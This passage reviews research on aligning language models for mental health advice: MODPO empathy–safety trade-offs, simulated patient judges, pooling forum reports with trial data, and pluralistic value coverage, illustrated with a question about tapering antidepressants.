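A developer can also train a model to write answers that do well with both patients and clinicians, instead of choosing between finished answers. Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues (2026) tried this with a mental health chatbot in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*. They surveyed 335 people who had had a mental health disorder in the previous two years, 124 of them students at one university and 211 recruited through Prolific. Participants ranked five qualities they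 might want in a therapist: empathy, active listening, trust and rapport, support for self-motivated change, and respect for autonomy. Empathy came first for 62.7%, although average importance ratings for all five were between 4.16 and 4.35 out of 5.

Safety wasn't in the survey. The researchers added it because they considered it non-negotiable in mental health care, whatever patients ranked first.

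They then had Mistral-7B write five replies to each of 2,379 posts from mental health forums on Reddit. Ranking all these replies would have taken a very large number of people, so the researchers used GPT-5 to simulate the patients. For each post, GPT-5 ranked the five replies on each quality 50 times, each time using a profile built from a different participant's survey answers. The best and worst replies overall became a training pair. A model trained on the empathy pairs alone wrote very empathetic replies. To include safety as well, the researchers used multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO), an extension of DPO.

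### How the margin works

In ordinary DPO, each reply has a score that rises as the assistant becomes more likely to give it. D is the preferred reply's score minus the rejected reply's. Training on empathy pairs raises D until sigmoid(D) matches how often judges choose the preferred reply for empathy.

MODPO subtracts a margin before making the prediction. Let m be the preferred reply's safety score minus the rejected reply's, according to a separate reward model. If empathy and safety have equal weight, the predicted probability becomes

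sigmoid(2D − m).

At the start of training D is 0, so the margin determines how hard each pair pushes the model:

| The more empathetic reply is... | m | Predicted probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points safer | 2 | 0.12 | 2.1 |
| equally safe | 0 | 0.50 | 0.7 |
| 2 points less safe | −2 | 0.88 | 0.1 |

A large penalty makes training greatly raise the probability of the more empathetic reply, so the model learns most from replies that are both more empathetic and safer. If the more empathetic reply is less safe, the formula already predicts the judges' choice, so the model learns little from it.

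Training can also lower the probability of an empathetic but unsafe reply. If e is the reply's lead in empathy, training settles at D = (e + m)/2. A reply that is 1 point more empathetic and 2 points less safe has D = −0.5, so the assistant learns to avoid it. If the reply is 3 points more empathetic instead, D is +0.5 and the assistant learns to prefer it.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), who invented MODPO, prove in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* that its ideal result is the same as that of training on a weighted sum of rewards. It therefore sets no minimum for any single reward. MODPO is more stable than reinforcement learning with several reward models and takes about a third of the computing. Zhou and colleagues wanted developers to train a range of models with different weights, so that groups with different priorities could each choose one. This is attractive for tone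 or length, but a developer would be unwise to offer patients a model with the weight on safety near zero.

Beikzadeh and colleagues include safety in the training objective, but enough extra empathy can outweigh any fixed loss of safety. The objective therefore doesn't prevent models from pleasing patients by compromising safety, although the researchers write that it does.

### What the extra goal cost and gained

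The researchers compared seven models on 600 new posts. GPT-5 again simulated the patients, using 50 profiles not used in training, and a majority vote decided which of two replies was better. Each model's win rate is averaged over its comparisons with the other six.

| Model | Empathy win rate | Safety win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on empathy pairs only (DPO) | 93.6% | 47.8% |
| Trained on empathy with a safety margin (MODPO) | 77.6% | 62.6% |
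| Trained on both sets of pairs with a joint formula | 70.8% | 62.7% |
| Average of an empathy model and a safety model | 52.5% | 58.4% |
| Trained to imitate the most empathetic replies | 20.9% | 44.8% |

Adding safety to the training lowered the empathy score by 16 points and raised the safety score by about 15. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the lower safety would have meant for patients. The scores are relative to other models, so a safety score of 62.6% doesn't mean that 62.6% of replies were safe. A model could do better in most comparisons and still write something dangerous to one person in fifty, if the other models were worse.

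Adding more goals reduced the benefit for safety. The model trained on empathy and safety beat the original Mistral on safety in 69.8% of comparisons and lost in 29.7%. When the researchers trained a model on all five qualities from the survey plus safety, patients preferred it overall, with a win rate of 74.1%, but it was no longer significantly safer than the original. If all six goals have equal weight, safety's weight falls from a half to a sixth. A developer who keeps adding goals that patients want may unintentionally weaken the safety goal.

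The choice of training goals also mattered. A model trained on safety and general rules of good conversation, such as being relevant and clear, had an overall win rate of 56.9%. Training on the therapeutic qualities from the survey produced replies that the simulated patients liked more, which is some evidence for asking patients what they want before training.

### Who judged the replies

The patient signal in this study is partly simulated, because participants said which qualities mattered to them but GPT-5 was used to judge which replies had those qualities. It was given 50 patient profiles with different ages, diagnoses and attitudes to therapy, but because one model played them all, their judgments are not independent and share the same blind spots. A profile that says "depression, moderate" also leaves out what it is like to run out of tablets small enough for the next step of a taper.

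The safety ratings used in training came from the same simulated patients, so the study is often closer to combining two things patients might want than to combining patients' views with clinicians'. Because patients miss many errors, a developer would do better to have clinicians judge safety and use the simulated patients only for tone.

Six licensed mental health professionals compared the six-goal model with the original Mistral on 100 posts, without knowing which was which. They preferred the six-goal model on every quality, though by a smaller margin on safety. People recruited through Prolific also preferred it in a similar comparison on 200 posts. Neither group compared the empathy-only model with the model trained on empathy and safety, so the evidence for the trade-off in the table comes only from GPT-5.

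On safety, GPT-5 agreed with the clinicians' majority in 71.6% of the cases that weren't ties, while a typical clinician agreed with the majority of the others in 80.0%. On overall preference, GPT-5 agreed with them 70.3% of the time, but it picked the trained model in every case, so this figure only reflects how often the clinicians picked that model. The clinicians' agreement with each other on overall preference was barely above chance, at 0.048 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

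For the tapering question, this kind of training could help an assistant respond warmly to someone frightened of withdrawal. It couldn't teach the assistant how long withdrawal lasts, because neither the survey nor the simulated rankings contain that information. Beikzadeh and colleagues suggest using their model to draft replies for therapists to review, and say any wider use would need separate systems to detect crises.

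### Pooling forum reports with trial results

When a question has a numerical answer, such as what share of people improve on a remedy, a developer could combine trials and forum posts into one estimate. Suppose the trials suggest that 20% of people improve, and this evidence carries as much weight as data from about 100 patients. A statistician can represent it as Beta(20, 80), a probability distribution over possible improvement rates with a mean of 20/(20 + 80) = 0.20. Each new patient who improves adds 1 to the first number, and each who doesn't adds 1 to the second.

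Adding 100 forum posts at full weight, 60 of which report improvement, gives Beta(80, 120), with a mean of 0.40 and a 95% range of about 0.33 to 0.47. This estimate could be wrong despite its narrow range. If the posts came from the earlier example of a useless remedy, where 20% of people improved anyway and were six times as likely to post as the rest, the true rate would still be 0.20, well outside the range.

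The obvious remedy is to count each post as only a fraction of a patient, which statisticians call a power prior. With a weight of 0.05, the 60 successes count as 3 and the 40 failures as 2. The result is Beta(23, 82), with a mean of about 0.22. This is much closer to the truth, but it is still too high, and it gets worse as the forum grows:

| Weight per post | Mean with 100 posts | Mean with 10,000 posts |
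|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

With 10,000 posts in the same proportions, the posts would count as 500 patients even after discounting, and would far outweigh the trials. A developer could cap the forum's total weight, but the choice of cap would then determine the result. Discounting treats the posts as weak evidence of the success rate the developer wants to estimate, when they may be strong evidence of a different rate, the one among people who post.

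Analysts could remove the bias if they knew the posting rates. If 30% of people who improve write a post and 5% of the others do, then 60 posts about improvement represent 60/0.30 = 200 people, and 40 posts about failure represent 40/0.05 = 800. The corrected success rate is 200/1,000, or 20%. Wrongly assuming that 20% of those who improved had posted would give 300 successes out of 1,100 people, or 27%.

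To learn the posting rates, researchers would have to find people who tried the remedy, perhaps through pharmacy records, and ask them whether it worked and whether they posted about it. But that survey would also measure directly how many people improved, so the forum posts would add little. The rates would be more useful if they held for other remedies on the same forum, because one survey could then correct many estimates. They may not hold, since someone who has spent two years tapering probably has more to say than someone who tried magnesium for a week.

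Pooling also requires both sources to measure the same thing. A trial might count withdrawal symptoms on a checklist after two weeks, while a forum member might use "bad withdrawal" to mean that she couldn't work for three months. Combining them would produce a number that describes neither. For now, an assistant telling someone how common severe withdrawal is should take the figure from studies that counted everyone who stopped the drug, explain what those studies measured, and leave forum posts out of the calculation.

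### Sorting statements by kind

In the remaining method, the assistant separates facts, experiences and judgements and uses a different source for each, rather than combining the two signals into a single score or estimate. It takes claims about the body from research and guidelines, and states how certain they are. It takes accounts of what withdrawal is like from patients, and says so. When a choice depends on the user's values, such as whether to taper slowly or quickly, the assistant asks, since psychiatrists and forum members can't know which the user would prefer.

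The first difficulty is sorting forum advice, because most of it mixes factual claims with value judgements. *Aspect-oriented Consumer Health Answer Summarization* (2024) labelled 4,418 sentences from 210 threads of health answers and counted 1,202 suggestions, 1,199 pieces of information and only 426 accounts of experience. Suggestions are the hardest to classify. For example, "Take it as slowly as you can" assumes that slower tapers are easier on the body and that avoiding symptoms matters more than finishing soon. The assistant needs to check the first assumption against evidence and ask the user whether they agree with the second.

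The PUMA competition showed that models often misjudge where one kind of statement ends and the next begins. In *YaleNLP @ PerAnsSumm 2025*, GPT-4o, given only written instructions, labelled passages better than any other single model. Further training on labelled threads lowered a Llama model's score from 0.40 to 0.37, so developers can't assume that more examples will solve the problem.

Getting a model to use someone's values instead of its own is also hard. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, wrote 50 cases in which two options were medically reasonable but favoured different values, such as protecting a psychiatric patient from harm or respecting a wish to go home. In 24 of the cases, neither option got more than 70% of the votes from 25 physicians. Twelve models answered each case ten times. In 82% of cases, a typical model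 gave the same recommendation at least nine times. The models were no less consistent on the cases that divided the physicians most.

Most of the models' priorities fell within the range that physicians showed. But as Chandak and colleagues point out, a single model in wide use would spread its own priorities to a great many patients, whereas patients who see different doctors will meet different priorities. The models had to pick one option in each case, and an assistant that laid out both would avoid some of the problem.

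Telling a model what the patient wants may not change its advice much. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) gave four models two cases, one in cancer care and one in cardiology, and added patient preferences, such as quality of life over length of life. The models acknowledged the patient's values every time, but their recommendations moved by an average of 0.5 to 1.1 points on a five-point scale from conservative to aggressive treatment, and not always in the expected direction. With no preference stated, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.0.

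Basu describes the gap between what the models acknowledged and what they recommended as a form of misalignment. That may be too strong, because a small change in recommendation is appropriate when the evidence clearly favours one treatment, and the models scored their own aggressiveness. The study was also a pilot with two cases and one run of each. Still, the results suggest that a model can say "I understand that quality of life matters most to you" without giving advice that reflects it. Instructing GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values first didn't make it more responsive. Having it score each treatment against those values seemed to help slightly, but the gain was not statistically significant.

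### Drafting an answer about antidepressants

For someone who has taken an antidepressant for years and asks how fast to stop, a sorted answer might have these parts:

| Part | Source | Draft wording |
|---|---|---|
| What the assistant needs to know | The user | Which drug do you take, at what dose, and for how long? Have you tried to stop before, and what happened? |
| What is fairly well established | Research and guidelines | Don't stop suddenly, because that makes withdrawal more likely. The risk also depends on the drug. |
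| What is uncertain | Research and guidelines | Nobody has shown which speed is best after years of use. Professional advice ranges from weeks to many months, and some people need longer. |
| What it can be like | Patients, with a link to the thread if they agreed to its use | Members of a withdrawal group often say the last small doses were the hardest. People who stopped easily are less likely to post, so this doesn't tell you how likely it is for you. |
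| What matters to you | The user | Would you find it worse to stay on the drug for longer or to risk a few bad weeks? Do you have exams, a new job or anything else coming up? |
| What to do next | Clinicians, with practical points from patients | Ask your prescriber or pharmacist about slower options and smaller doses, and agree how you will adjust the plan if symptoms are hard to bear. Get urgent help if you have thoughts of suicide. |

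The draft has no dosing schedule because the assistant doesn't yet know the drug, and a schedule written before the person has answered would probably matter more to them than the rest of the draft. Once they have answered, a prescriber can turn their priorities into a plan and adjust it over time.

This is long for a reply to a one-line question, and anxious people may not read to the end. The assistant could start with the warning against stopping suddenly and ask about the drug, then cover the rest over the next few messages. It should give the warning in its first reply, since many people never send a second message.

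### When the fact is in dispute

Sorting works less well if the source for facts is wrong or divided. Suppose the person asks whether taking the drug for ten years will make withdrawal worse than taking it for one. This is a question about the body, so the assistant looks for research. But researchers still disagree, so the assistant finds the right kind of source without getting an answer.

The assistant can still explain that researchers disagree, that most trials covered short periods of use, and that the lack of evidence about ten-year users doesn't show that they will be fine. It can add that both sides would watch for symptoms and slow down if necessary. It shouldn't ask the user to choose the answer that suits her, because the effect of ten years on the drug isn't a matter of preference.

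The method can also fail more subtly, when labelling a patient's report as an experience keeps it from being treated as evidence. In 2015, an assistant that sorted statements into facts and experiences would have taken the facts from NICE and told a long-term user that about four weeks of withdrawal was normal. It would have presented forum accounts of much longer withdrawals politely and with attribution, but they would not have changed the facts it gave.

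A developer can reduce this risk by counting accounts that conflict with the factual part of an answer. If many people describe symptoms that began soon after a dose cut and lasted far longer than the duration given in the guideline, the assistant should say that the guideline may not cover such cases, and the developer should send the reports to clinicians and drug safety researchers. Such accounts can at least show that withdrawal is not always brief.

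### Showing a range of values

Researchers in pluralistic alignment, who want models to reflect the variety of people's values instead of an average, have developed methods that overlap with this one. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of pluralistic model. An Overton-pluralistic model, named after the Overton window (the range of political ideas the public finds acceptable), presents every reasonable answer. A steerable model answers from whichever perspective the user requests, and a distributional model gives each answer as often as people in some population would.

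For the tapering question, an Overton reply would describe quick and slow plans and why people choose each. A steerable model could answer as someone who cares most about getting off the drug soon. A distributional model would be poorly suited to giving advice. If 70% of patients preferred slow tapers, it would recommend a slow one 70% of the time, so two people in the same position could get different advice by chance. It would be more useful for predicting how a group of patients might answer a survey.

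*VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) tests all three for health, using 18,846 items from opinion surveys, international polls and collections of moral dilemmas. Subjects include vaccination, abortion, end-of-life care and homeopathy. A model picked out the items about health, and people who checked a tenth of them agreed in about 80% of cases. The score for an Overton item is the share of relevant values that a reply covers. For "abstain from vaccination", these values are health, autonomy and a duty to protect others.

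ModPlural, a method in which a main model draws on six smaller ones trained on text from different communities, did worse than simply telling the main model to reflect diverse values. The researchers had expected it to do better. The text came from left-wing, centrist and right-wing news and social media, so it isn't surprising that the smaller models added little on questions such as kidney donation. Models trained on text from patient communities might do better, but none of these studies tested them.

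*Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (Zhong, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) replaces the six trained models with invented characters. For each question, its system, EthosAgents, writes six personas, each with a core value, an ethical outlook, a duty, an emotion and a role, such as a "public health steward" who cares about collective wellbeing. A model comments on the question as each persona, and the main model summarises the comments. A later method, *VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), picks six relevant values from a list and adjusts the model's internal activity to produce a comment that expresses each one.

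These are the percentages of values that each approach covered:

| Main model | No special instruction | Told to reflect diverse values | ModPlural | EthosAgents | VISPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 20.8 | 22.9 | 15.4 | 23.1 | **35.9** |
| Gemma-7B | 38.6 | 40.6 | 22.2 | 30.2 | **43.8** |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.4 | 34.4 | 22.3 | **44.3** | 36.5 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 18.9 | 27.4 | 24.5 | 25.4 | **30.7** |
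| LLaMA2-13B | 19.4 | 33.0 | 14.8 | 22.3 | **35.3** |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.3 | 29.4 | 25.1 | **42.7** | 37.9 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 26.7 | 32.2 | 18.1 | 21.1 | 34.9 |

EthosAgents beat the plain model with five of seven models. But Zhong and colleagues didn't compare it with the one-sentence instruction to reflect diverse values, which did better than EthosAgents with four of the seven. VISPA beat the instruction with all seven. In the other two modes, reflecting a requested value and matching the answers of real populations, EthosAgents beat both the plain model and ModPlural with nearly every main model. VISPA matched real populations more closely than EthosAgents with most of the models.

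The best model in the table missed more than half the values. All the models in the table are several generations old, and current ones would probably cover more. Shetty and colleagues also found that replies with more sentences tended to score higher, so part of the score reflects length.

The score doesn't measure whether a reply is true. A reply about refusing a vaccine could cover the values of health, autonomy and the duty to protect others while also claiming that the vaccine causes autism. The personas have the same limitation. They can disagree about whether a two-year taper is worth it, but they can't establish how long withdrawal lasts. If one persona's answer is weeks and another's is years, the summary will look balanced but leave the reader no better informed.

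Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if "significant swaths of the population would agree", so a popular falsehood could qualify. They warn about false balance and suggest showing how much support each answer has, or restricting the range of answers on grounds such as safety. In medicine, that restriction has to be based on evidence. An assistant could present several views on whether a slow taper is worth the extra months, because patients can reasonably differ. It should not present "stopping overnight is harmless" as another view, however many people in a poll agreed with it.
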